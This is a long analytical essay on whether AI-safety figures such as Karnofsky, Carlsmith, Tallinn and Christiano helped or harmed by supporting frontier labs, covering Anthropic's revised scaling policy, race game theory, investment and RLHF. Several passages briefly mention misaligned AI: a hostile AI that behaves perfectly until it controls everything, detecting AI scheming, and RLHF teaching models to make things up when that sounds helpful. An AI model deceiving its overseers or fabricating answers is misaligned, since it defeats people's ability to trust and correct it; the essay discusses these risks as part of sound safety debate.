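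Karnofsky conceded that Wiblin would be right if Anthropic were the only company taking precautions. Karnofsky's case depends on other companies copying those precautions. He expected that if several leading companies did so, most of the world's AI systems would help catch the bad ones. He thought the side with more resources would then probably win, much as the police usually keep criminals in check despite having to follow more rules. He admitted that biological weapons might be an exception, because attack may be easier than defence.

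This reply works only if the careful companies are also ahead. Karnofsky acknowledged this when he hoped that the less responsible ones would be behind, "because if they're not, then we do have a problem". But to stay ahead, a careful company has to keep building better models, which is what its critics blame it for. Anyone who credits Anthropic with S on these grounds also has to accept a larger T.

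Some evidence suggests that precautions spread. Most leading companies now have a version of the safety policy that Karnofsky helped to invent in 2023, and he thought that most actual or likely regulation borrowed heavily from these policies. The policy also changed Anthropic, whose security team said it needed more people to meet the new standard, and got them. He was more cautious about alignment, saying that the main techniques had spread widely but that people disagree about whether they make AI safer or only more useful.

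He admitted that he had not been sure a company could do all this and compete. A few years earlier, he had thought Anthropic might have to either drop out of contention or behave like everyone else. By 2025 he thought it was competing while behaving differently, but he added that this might not last.

### Slightly better than a coin toss

Near the end of the interview, Wiblin asked how often work on AI backfires. He suggested that people could now be about 60% sure that work on alignment or security would help rather than hurt. Karnofsky said the true odds were probably worse than 51 to 49, and that anyone who feels confident of improving the next several billion years is wrong.

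Most of his examples were good projects that might do harm. A researcher might find a way to detect scheming by AI systems, and people might then relax too early or abandon another method that would have worked. A technique for controlling AI could help the wrong humans seize power. Someone might do excellent safety work but annoy the one person whose cooperation mattered. He said he had to live with the possibility that his own effect would be negative.

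Wiblin found it odd that doubling all the safety work in the world should be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the chance would be higher, because the noise falls as the sample grows. In a simple model, each person independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. A hundred such people together have about a 54% chance of doing more good than harm, and ten thousand have about a 98% chance.

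The argument works only if the ten thousand people's chances of success are independent. If they all rely on the same idea, their chance of success is the same 51% as one person's, and if the idea is wrong, they will all do harm. Effective altruists read the same essays, take money from the same few donors and often work for the same company. Karnofsky advised eight or nine out of every ten talented people who care about safety to go to the most responsible company they can think of, and the others to go elsewhere. He had good reasons, since they would work better among like-minded colleagues and would reward the company for being careful. But if joining that company is a mistake, most of them will have made it.

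His doubts are also in tension with his firm rejection of the prisoner's dilemma. A person who thinks each intervention has nearly even odds of backfiring should not be very sure that the world would be worse if everyone like him left the labs. He could reply that everyone faces this uncertainty, since people outside the labs also risk doing harm, and that he still has to choose.

Wiblin guessed that Karnofsky's family had a stake in Anthropic worth tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, and by the time the company went public in 2026 that guess was surely far too low. Karnofsky called concern about this conflict of interest completely legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money but didn't expect anyone to believe him, and he advised people to judge his arguments and allow for his incentives.

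That is good advice, but it is hard to follow because several of his arguments rest on things outsiders can't check, including what the leaders of other labs say in private and what Anthropic's founders are like. Readers have to decide how far to trust someone with a large stake in the answer.

### Carlsmith's more cautious verdict

Carlsmith knew Karnofsky's arguments well but was sure of fewer of them. He went to Anthropic to help write the description of how its model, Claude, should think and behave. Shortly before he started, Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published on 3 November, that he thought Anthropic was "net positive in expectation", meaning that its possible good and bad effects, weighted by how likely each one is, add up to something good.

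Carlsmith's main reason resembles Karnofsky's. Frontier companies can do useful things that others can't, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the best models or giving credible warnings, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He weighed this against the company's part in speeding up the AI race and in risky development. When he imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he felt worse about the one without it.

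He also wrote that he was less sure than he would like to be, and in a footnote he raised the usual difficulty of working out what all Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Carlsmith thought that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who care most about safety, and counted this among the arguments that the company could be net negative. He joined anyway, and admitted that he was making the problem slightly worse.

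He was also wary of any story in which Anthropic does good by doing something that cripples its business. This caution is sensible, and it counts against much of what the company's early supporters hoped for. If Anthropic won't make very costly sacrifices, S has to come from cheap measures like the ones Karnofsky described.

Carlsmith did not think that judging Anthropic good or bad overall settled whether he should work there. As a first approximation, he wrote, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. He thought that several safety researchers he knew were right to work at companies much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative. So someone who believes that founding a lab was a mistake can consistently believe that it is right to take a safety job there.

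He was still uneasy about the company. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify such a risk, and that the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will build it anyway. He knew people could easily abuse this argument, for example because they want to be part of the action.

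Like Karnofsky, Carlsmith started from the premise that some companies plan to keep racing whatever anyone else does. He wrote that even someone who chooses policies for everyone with similar reasoning therefore can't influence them. He acknowledged the possible reply that one should act on the policy these companies would adopt if they were better informed, but he found this a less natural way to think.

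Carlsmith thought that Anthropic might one day have to leave the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away, and he wished he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that if he ran such a company, he would stop on seeing concrete signs that an AI capable of unlimited harm meant to do it. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would alarm the world or only make people laugh. But a well-disguised hostile AI would give no clear signs, and Karnofsky himself described one that behaves perfectly until it is in charge of everything.

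After Carlsmith published the post, a LessWrong reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and perhaps to raise children. Another Anthropic employee said that the value of his own shares explained a tiny part of his biases, and another reader answered that people can't observe everything that influences them. Carlsmith said he might give up the shares if his role changed. Karnofsky can hardly do the same, because the shares come from his wife's part in founding the company.

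### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with Paul Christiano and the evaluators at METR on the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company lists dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the protections it must have in place if they do. If it can't provide the protections, it should pause. Anthropic adopted such a policy that year, and many people took it as a promise to stop if things became too dangerous, whatever its competitors did.

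Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy without that promise on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and Karnofsky's boss, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

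Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new policy. In 2025 he told Wiblin that the company needed to get rid of some of the "unilateral pause stuff". In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the announcement, he took significant responsibility for the decision and wrote that he was excited about the new policy. He did not share the common view that the change was sad but necessary.

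Karnofsky's main practical argument was that Anthropic had no plausible way to reach the next level of protection in time, short of pausing for perhaps years or doing something equally drastic. He would consider this if the rest of the industry were sure to do the same, but he didn't believe it would. Most readers had understood the old policy to require that level of protection, which would guard Anthropic's most capable models against thieves working for governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would be capable enough to need it within two years.

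He also argued that if one company paused alone, the pause would probably fail as a warning. In May 2025 Anthropic added extra protections because it could no longer show that its models would give little help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company can prove neither safety nor danger, and thought that people would see a pause as a false alarm. But he accepted that pausing alone might someday be the best choice.

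GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause. This is a strong argument against the old rule. It also means that the commitment to stop was beginning to distort the company's judgment, although it had not yet stopped anything.

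Critics mostly attacked Anthropic for breaking its promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous, though he noted that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had called it empty. On the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, a reader who wanted to give Yudkowsky credit asked where he had said so beforehand.

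Karnofsky said in his defence that he had never intended the policies to make a company pause alone. METR's first description of them supports this, because it included an escape clause for a company whose rivals kept going. But to use the clause, the company had to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe and posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he would now tone down that language, and the clause is much easier to use without the admission.

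Other people at Anthropic had made stronger claims. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post remembered employees saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another doubted that Karnofsky had been consistent, since he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression. By then, people had taken jobs there, and perhaps invested, because of it.

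If Anthropic would have broken the promise as soon as it became hard to keep, then dropping it early removed very little protection and was honest with the public. Karnofsky seems to believe something close to this, since he told Wiblin that some companies had made commitments they would not keep. He had also lost some faith in unusual corporate structures, which he had favoured when little else seemed solid, and now called Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust an ongoing experiment that guaranteed nothing. Supporters who justified their help in 2021 by pointing to the company's rules and structure can no longer rely on either as firmly.

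### Who wants to slow down?

GovAI described Anthropic's main reason for the new policy as a collective action problem, but Karnofsky more or less denies that the race is one. On Anthropic's account, every company would accept a slower race if the others did, so an agreement could slow them all. Karnofsky's account implies that too few parties would be willing to agree. Although he led the rewrite of the policy and his account differs from the company's, both accounts lead to the decision not to pause alone.

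Carlsmith offered a third description after joining Anthropic, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice even if the other side stops. Carlsmith argued that this may not be true of AI, because a player who races alone still risks destroying the world, including himself. In his example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if yours alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if your rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

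To see what follows, one has to put values on the worlds that survive. Say that a world you lead is worth 1 to you, a world you share is worth 0.8, a world your rival leads is worth 0.2, and extinction is worth nothing. If both rush, each has an even chance of getting there first. Your expected results are then:

| | Your rival waits | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.29 |

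Economists call a situation a stag hunt when each rival should wait if the other waits but rush if the other rushes. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they don't trust the others. A stag hunt is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because nobody has to force the players to keep an agreement that suits them both. Expectations also matter, and Carlsmith warned that a player who assumes its rival will rush may cause the rival to do so.

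For a player who thinks there is no risk of extinction, rushing alone is worth 1 and waiting together only 0.8. Like the tiger in Karnofsky's analogy, he rushes whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith agreed that such players exist and can make things worse than in either game. But unlike a tiger, a person who doubts the danger may change his mind when he sees new evidence.

Wiblin had also suggested to Karnofsky that the leaders of other labs might secretly wish they could slow down. Karnofsky replied that, if so, he would be wrong and embarrassed, but that he would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

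On 6 September 2026, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Six days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the call. Zuckerberg did not, and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. President Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

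Karnofsky was right about Zuckerberg but apparently wrong about Musk. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies that the two movements helped most, had all said they wanted a slower race. Among those three, at least, the race looks much more like a coordination problem than Karnofsky allowed.

Their words may not mean much, because a company gives up nothing by favouring a slowdown that everyone has to join, and one that is behind gains if the leaders slow down first. Two months before he endorsed Amodei's call, Musk told The Economist that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. METR estimated that Anthropic itself had roughly doubled its speed in a year. But Anthropic's speedup does little to support Karnofsky's view, because a company that asks everyone to slow down while going faster itself is behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

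His argument can still hold in a weaker form. Even if most of the leading labs are willing, one unwilling company or country may be enough to keep the race going. How much this matters depends on how far behind the unwilling ones are. If the willing labs are nine months ahead of Meta and the Chinese companies, they could together spend up to nine months on safety without losing first place. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". To get years, they would need governments, and Karnofsky agrees. He told Wiblin that he saw no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy.

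The events of 2026 do more damage to his argument when it is applied to earlier decisions. Karnofsky admitted that the race was more of a coordination problem when fewer companies were in it. In 2015 and 2021 there were far fewer, their leaders talked about the danger constantly, and they had much less money at stake. If these leaders could agree in 2026 that they were moving too fast, it is harder to argue that nobody would have listened when the movements were helping to start their companies. The best evidence for Karnofsky's view is what the leaders did at the time, such as Altman's 2022 email to his board about making it harder for new competitors to raise money.

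## Jaan Tallinn on investing in AI companies to fund safety work

Jaan Tallinn led the funding round that got Anthropic started, the company Karnofsky and Carlsmith later joined. In 2025 he commented on a LessWrong post that accused Anthropic's founders of speeding up AI in the name of safety. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said he was open to improving it. Remmelt Ellen, who wrote the post and has helped to run AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, took him up on the offer.

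### What he bought

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that Tallinn was sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. It puts his investments since then at more than $100 million in over 100 companies. He owned 1% of DeepMind and sat on its board. He offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei and others there regularly, but never put money into the lab. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch at once.

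Tallinn paid about $60 million in all for his shares from Anthropic's first two rounds, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. Sources differ on the company's value in the first round. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives PitchBook's figure of $461 million, while CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* gives $623 million. Adding the $124 million raised in that round to the lower figure gives only $585 million, so confusing the company's value before the round with its value after doesn't fully explain the gap.

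Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes that Tallinn has not disclosed his exact stake in Anthropic, but Forbes estimates it at 1.15%. A stake that size was worth $15.6 billion at the price Anthropic set for its flotation in November 2026, about 260 times what he paid. It was worth about $21 billion when trading opened the next day, but by 24 November the shares had fallen below the flotation price.

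NDTV Profit, relaying CNBC, reports that people familiar with the investment said Tallinn did not expect it to make money. If they are right, funding safety work out of the profits can't have been his main reason for investing in 2021. He gave other reasons in earlier years. He told the Estonian newspaper Äripäev that he invested in AI companies only to be there and talk to people. In Ärileht's 2021 article *IT-maailma superstaar Jaan Tallinn annetab kümneid miljoneid eurosid*, he admitted buying stakes in several firms only to hinder developments that might become dangerous. In 2024 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast Manifold, that he wanted a voice in the companies and wanted to displace investors who didn't care, while trying not to speed the companies up. He also said, "I'm always like a small investor," although he led Anthropic's first round.

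Tallinn's profits could justify his investment in Anthropic even if he gave that reason late, but only if his other claims are also true, most importantly that his money did little to speed up AI development.

### Whether Anthropic needed him

Tallinn thinks AI would not have come more slowly without him, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. People who ask him why he funds something he fears usually assume the opposite. If he had declined to invest in Anthropic, he wrote, venture capitalists would probably have funded it from the start, as they funded several other companies that people from OpenAI founded.

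Tallinn seems to have tested at the time whether other investors would fund Anthropic in his place. Ámbito reports that before closing the deal, he asked Amodei to seek competing offers from venture funds, so that his money would replace another investor's rather than add to the total. His remark on LessWrong that Anthropic could have raised an equal sum without him, "perhaps even at a better valuation", suggests that Amodei received at least one serious offer. Open Philanthropy's published case for its OpenAI grant describes no similar precaution.

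On the other side, the Anthropic backers that AI Business named in 2021 included no venture capital firms. Tallinn says this was because the founders didn't want such firms' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. The journalist Karen Hao concluded in her book on OpenAI that investors elsewhere in Silicon Valley held back from putting huge sums into scaled-up models until ChatGPT came out. That is a reason to doubt that Anthropic could have raised billions in 2021, but its first round was for $124 million, and its founders had just built GPT-3. Ellen had argued that the company would have struggled to get going without Tallinn and Moskovitz, but he ended by accepting that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

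Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere, but his investment may still have added to the total going into AI. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023, but a venture fund that loses a deal still has its cash. If the fund invests that cash in another AI company, the industry has gained Tallinn's $60 million, and displacing the fund has only changed who owns which company. If it invests in a biotech firm instead, he has kept its money out of AI. Funds that specialise in AI would tend to choose another AI company.

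Displacing other investors may have mattered more for control. A venture firm that leads a round normally expects a board seat. Tallinn didn't want one and argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, and Tallinn credits the company with waiting because of safety concerns. Investors who wanted revenue might have pressed it to launch a chatbot months before ChatGPT. Preventing that pressure is a stronger argument for his investment than any of the three he gave on LessWrong, though nobody can show that a venture-backed Anthropic would have launched first.

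The effect also did not last long. Venture capital firms first invested in the third round, in 2023, and an investor from Spark Capital, which had put in the most, took a board seat. Muehlhauser left the board about a year later.

### Giving away shares he can't sell

Tallinn also claims that he gives more when he is richer, and his record roughly supports this. When Ärileht interviewed him in July 2021, he had just finished a $10 million round of giving. Ellen noted that grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main public channel for Tallinn's giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear on the fund's page. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*, a machine-compiled profile that deserves some caution, lists only $51 million for his total giving in 2024, and $34 million through the fund in 2025.

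Very little of this can have come from Anthropic. When Ellen asked why the fund's evaluators sometimes couldn't make grants they wanted to, Tallinn blamed the difficulty of selling his assets and the price of cryptocurrency. If the 2025 figure is right, his grants through the fund fell that year while Anthropic's value rose steeply. His giving depends on how much of his wealth he can turn into cash, and until November 2026 he couldn't easily cash in his Anthropic shares.

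Tallinn still has to wait to sell, because Anthropic has barred some holders of more than 0.5% from selling for up to a year. If he then gave away $51 million a year, his $15.6 billion stake would last about three centuries. In April 2026 he told Hsu that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on building AI and almost certainly less than $1 billion on making it safe. If he instead gave away a tenth of his stake each year, he could more than double the safety spending by himself. This is the strongest argument for his policy, and it can be checked within a few years by seeing whether he gives the money away.

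Tallinn has openly questioned whether the money would do good. In 2024 he told Hsu that developers immediately use nearly every safety advance to make AI more capable. Two years later he said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that a donor can be confident of having an effect without knowing whether it is good or bad. He wrote that this doubt comes up repeatedly when the fund's evaluators debate grants.

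Ellen thought Tallinn should spend the money on different things. The fund's published priorities for restraining AI included liability laws, warning labels, committees with a veto over training runs and a global off-switch. Ellen found most of them too complicated to put real pressure on the companies, which he expected to go along with the procedures and undermine them later. He suggested instead paying organisers to help local residents block data centres. Tallinn agreed that the priorities needed updating and passed the criticism on to the people redrafting them.

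### Being rich when AI moves fast

Tallinn also wrote that the world needs his philanthropy more if AI progresses faster. AI shares are worth most in that case, so they work as a hedge. Suppose a safety grant does three times as much good if powerful AI is five years away as it does if powerful AI is twenty years away. A donor should then want more money in the five-year case, even if that means having less in the twenty-year case, and holding AI shares has this effect.

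The reasoning is sound, but it supports owning AI shares rather than funding an AI lab. Someone who buys Nvidia shares gets a similar hedge and can sell them quickly. The money goes to the previous owner, so it barely speeds up AI development, whereas an investor in a lab's first round pays for researchers and computing power. Nvidia would have made Tallinn far less than 260 times his money, but if he didn't expect to profit from Anthropic, he can't have chosen it for the size of the return.

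Shares in a private company are also a poor hedge if AI advances very quickly, because the owner may not be able to sell in time. A LessWrong user asked Tallinn whether he had managed to take any profits out of Anthropic, and how likely he was to do so before it was too late. Tallinn conceded that his policy "does not work too well" if AI is very close. The concession matters because, as he told Hsu in April 2026, he thought powerful AI was probably years away rather than decades, and he mostly deferred to forecasters such as those behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The restriction on selling his Anthropic shares could last until November 2027.

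### Several investors with the same policy

Tallinn also called the complaint that people who fear AI shouldn't invest in it "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective" (functional decision theory), and mentioned that Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He noted that his policy matched those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tallinn co-founded to reduce risks from AI.

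He explained that he used the term loosely, to mean policy-level reasoning in general. For Anthropic's first round, that means asking what would have happened if he, Moskovitz and the other worried backers had all withdrawn.

In a hypothetical case, three investors who are afraid of AI each consider joining a new lab's first funding round. Each expects to make $1 billion and give all of it to safety work. Each $1 billion of safety work reduces existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, and each year sooner that AI arrives increases it by 1 point. If one investor stays out, the other two and some venture funds fill the gap in about four days, or 0.01 years. If all three stay out, the lab loses half a year because it has no lead investor and no one in the safety community to help it recruit.

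| | One investor, if the others go ahead anyway | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Money for safety work | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Risk removed (points) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| AI comes sooner by | 0.01 years | 0.5 years |
| Risk added (points) | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Net effect (points) | +0.09 | −0.20 |

Each of the three investors correctly calculates that her own investment makes the world 0.09 points safer, but together they make it 0.2 points more dangerous. This is because nearly all of the half-year depends on the three of them acting alike, and none of them includes that part in her calculation.

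The three investors would break even if their joint withdrawal delayed the lab by 0.3 years, a little under four months. If venture funds could have replaced them within a month, the policy was good. The break-even point also depends on the quality of the safety work. If three of every five grants help and two do just as much harm, the benefit is a fifth as large, and the investors break even at about three weeks.

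Tallinn's real profits are much larger than those in the example. At the same rate, $15.6 billion would reduce risk by 1.56 points and offset more than a year and a half of acceleration. The rate surely wouldn't hold for so much money, since the fifteenth billion would do less than the first, but a return that large leaves a lot of room for the rate to fall.

The concession has critics too. Dai doubts that the theory applies to human decisions. Another commenter argued that such reasoning can influence only people who also believe in it, so everyone else will go on investing as before. This is a fair objection to the theory, but the worry about Anthropic's first round doesn't depend on the theory. A lead investor influences other investors because people who trust his judgment follow him in. These backers also knew one another, and Ellen wrote that Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest.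 They could have agreed to stay out, as Ellen thinks they should have. He admitted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that the safety community would have lost its influence there as well as the profits.

Investments made under this policy can also undermine one another over time. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that Demis Hassabis once planned for DeepMind to build up a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. He said the plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and then in Anthropic. Each investment was defensible when he made it, but he funded both the company that needed a lead and one of the rivals that made a lead impossible. OpenAI had already spoiled the plan by 2021, though, so Anthropic contributed less to its failure.

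### What an investment tells other people

Ellen also objected that when a well-known safety donor invests in an AI company, people can reasonably take it as a sign that he approves of the company's existence, and it becomes socially harder for him to criticise the company in public. These objections apply however much money Anthropic could have raised elsewhere.

Tallinn agreed that approval was a problem. He wrote that the worry had given him pause when he invested, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around that time. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that having "aligned" investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He later told Hsu that lab leaders who admit the danger find it easier to hire, because talented people know that AI could get out of hand. He saw Mark Zuckerberg's need to spend billions on talent as some evidence that dismissing the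 danger makes hiring harder. If a reputation for caution helps that much, the endorsement may have done more for Anthropic than the $60 million, because venture funds could have replaced the money but couldn't have vouched for the company to people who feared AI.

The record only partly supports the idea that investing would silence Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI experiments, and he complained to Semafor that Anthropic and other labs he had funded didn't sign it. He called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be handling such dangerous technology, which is not something an investor normally says about his own company. But when Hsu asked in 2024 if he ever went to Anthropic's offices and yelled at Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he didn't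 try, because it wouldn't work.

Ellen also suggested that if Tallinn suspected a start-up would do more harm than good, but expected venture capitalists to fund it anyway, he could publish his concerns before investing. Engineers thinking of applying would then know what to watch for, and outsiders could hold the executives to account. Tallinn addressed this only indirectly. He said that investors hardly ever worry that a start-up might be net negative, because outside AI it almost never is, and that this habit makes it hard for them to see AI as an exception. He recalled an event in San Francisco where leading technology executives talked about creating lots of externalities, as if these could only be good.

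This explains the behaviour of other investors, but Tallinn himself had a specific worry. He told Semafor in April 2023, almost two years after the first round, that he had had mixed feelings about Anthropic. It was great to have a lab focused on safety, he said, but "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. If he had published that warning in May 2021, people deciding whether to join Anthropic would have had it before they chose, and he would have lost little by doing so.

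Tallinn is cautious in judging his decision to invest, even though his stake has grown 260-fold. When he imagined a world where he had declined, it didn't seem obviously better to him, but he added that the difference might not be visible yet.

### What his voice was worth

By April 2023 Tallinn had largely given up on steering the labs from within. After the labs declined to sign the letter, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and that their leaders worried in private but avoided public steps to address the problem. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train a model.

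That November, days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world shouldn't rely on them to work as intended. He said he was still confused about what had happened, but that traders on a prediction market now expected it to turn out badly for AI risk. His own largest investment, Anthropic, depended on a scheme of the same type. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is also voluntary, and effective altruists supplied much of the thinking behind it.

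*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later post on the EA Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only second-best models, then released frontier models without admitting that the policy had changed. Tallinn hasn't made this complaint in his exchange with Ellen or his interviews with Hsu. If the claim is true, it further weakens his position, because he was also wrong about what the company would do with the money, which his test of whether venture capital would have funded Anthropic anyway didn't address.

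By 2026 Tallinn described his influence as very modest. He told Hsu that he had refused a board seat at Anthropic because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute. He also said that each stakeholder's voice had counted for less as the company's board grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from outside San Francisco. Anthropic had just delayed the release of Claude Mythos, its most capable model, and he considered the delay the first serious sign that a lab could restrain itself. When Hsu asked if he had played any part in it, he said not directly, and that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

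Tallinn's friends still justify the investment by saying that someone less concerned about safety might otherwise have taken his place at Anthropic, according to ERR News, the English service of Estonia's public broadcaster, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* profile of him in September 2026. In his own statement for the profile, Tallinn said that "we and our children" would have a better chance of surviving if more people demanded to understand the risk and spoke up about it. He had told Hsu in April that he was moving from lobbying legislators, which had achieved little under the current American administration, to building popular demand for rules. He expects to fund that campaign partly by selling shares in a company it is meant to restrain.

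## Paul Christiano and Scott Alexander on the training method behind ChatGPT

Paul Christiano led much of the early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that most researchers had thought impractical. He gave OpenAI this technique, whereas Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied the labs with money that other investors might have provided. Christiano was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, and he left the lab before it used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

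In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano argued that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had been worth doing and had barely sped up AI progress. That November, Scott Alexander listed RLHF among effective altruism's achievements and described it as the technique widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. The two defences are hard to accept together, because if RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT, it also contributed substantially to the AI race that followed.

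### How RLHF works

A language model starts out by learning to continue text. Its developers show it an enormous amount of writing and adjust it until it is good at predicting the next word. Such a model doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one exam question, it may write another, because that is what usually comes next in an exam paper. Developers typically turn it into an assistant in these steps:

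1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%.
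4. The language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide a great deal of training.
5. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, so that training maximises r − βD. D measures how far the model has drifted, and β sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty, the model tends to find strange answers that score well but that no person would like.

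The method attracted safety researchers because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to write down a rule for producing one. Christiano (2023) explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it towards the actions that people judged best. They would judge each action by how much they expected to like its consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He first wrote about this in 2015. Most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many people in AI safety, thought that human judgments would cost too much.

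Christiano never thought that RLHF would be enough. People find it hard to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. He wanted to overcome the objection about cost so that researchers would start on these harder problems. One proposed solution is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. It needs much of the same machinery as RLHF.

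When Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered testing the method with simulated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people straight away, and the experiment went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving then built a team to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team and helped refine the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Another team, which Ryan Lowe came to lead, put it into OpenAI's products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

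RLHF suited both safety research and chatbots because it trains a model to do what people want. It also gives a company some control over what the model refuses to say, which was useful because earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things. But it rewards answers that look good to the people comparing them, so a model can learn to make something up when that sounds more helpful than saying it doesn't know.

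### Christiano's estimate of a few days

Long after he published the post, Christiano added a footnote with estimates he called wild guesses. He wrote that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had made progress a few tenths of a percent faster in those years and had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

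He also thought that having something like ChatGPT a week earlier did little harm, and might even have helped, because people in 2018 were doing so little each week to reduce the risk from AI. Karnofsky has defended the early support for the labs in a similar way.

Christiano thought the effect was small for several reasons. He wrote that RLHF wasn't yet very important to the companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix the obvious faults. He argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small.

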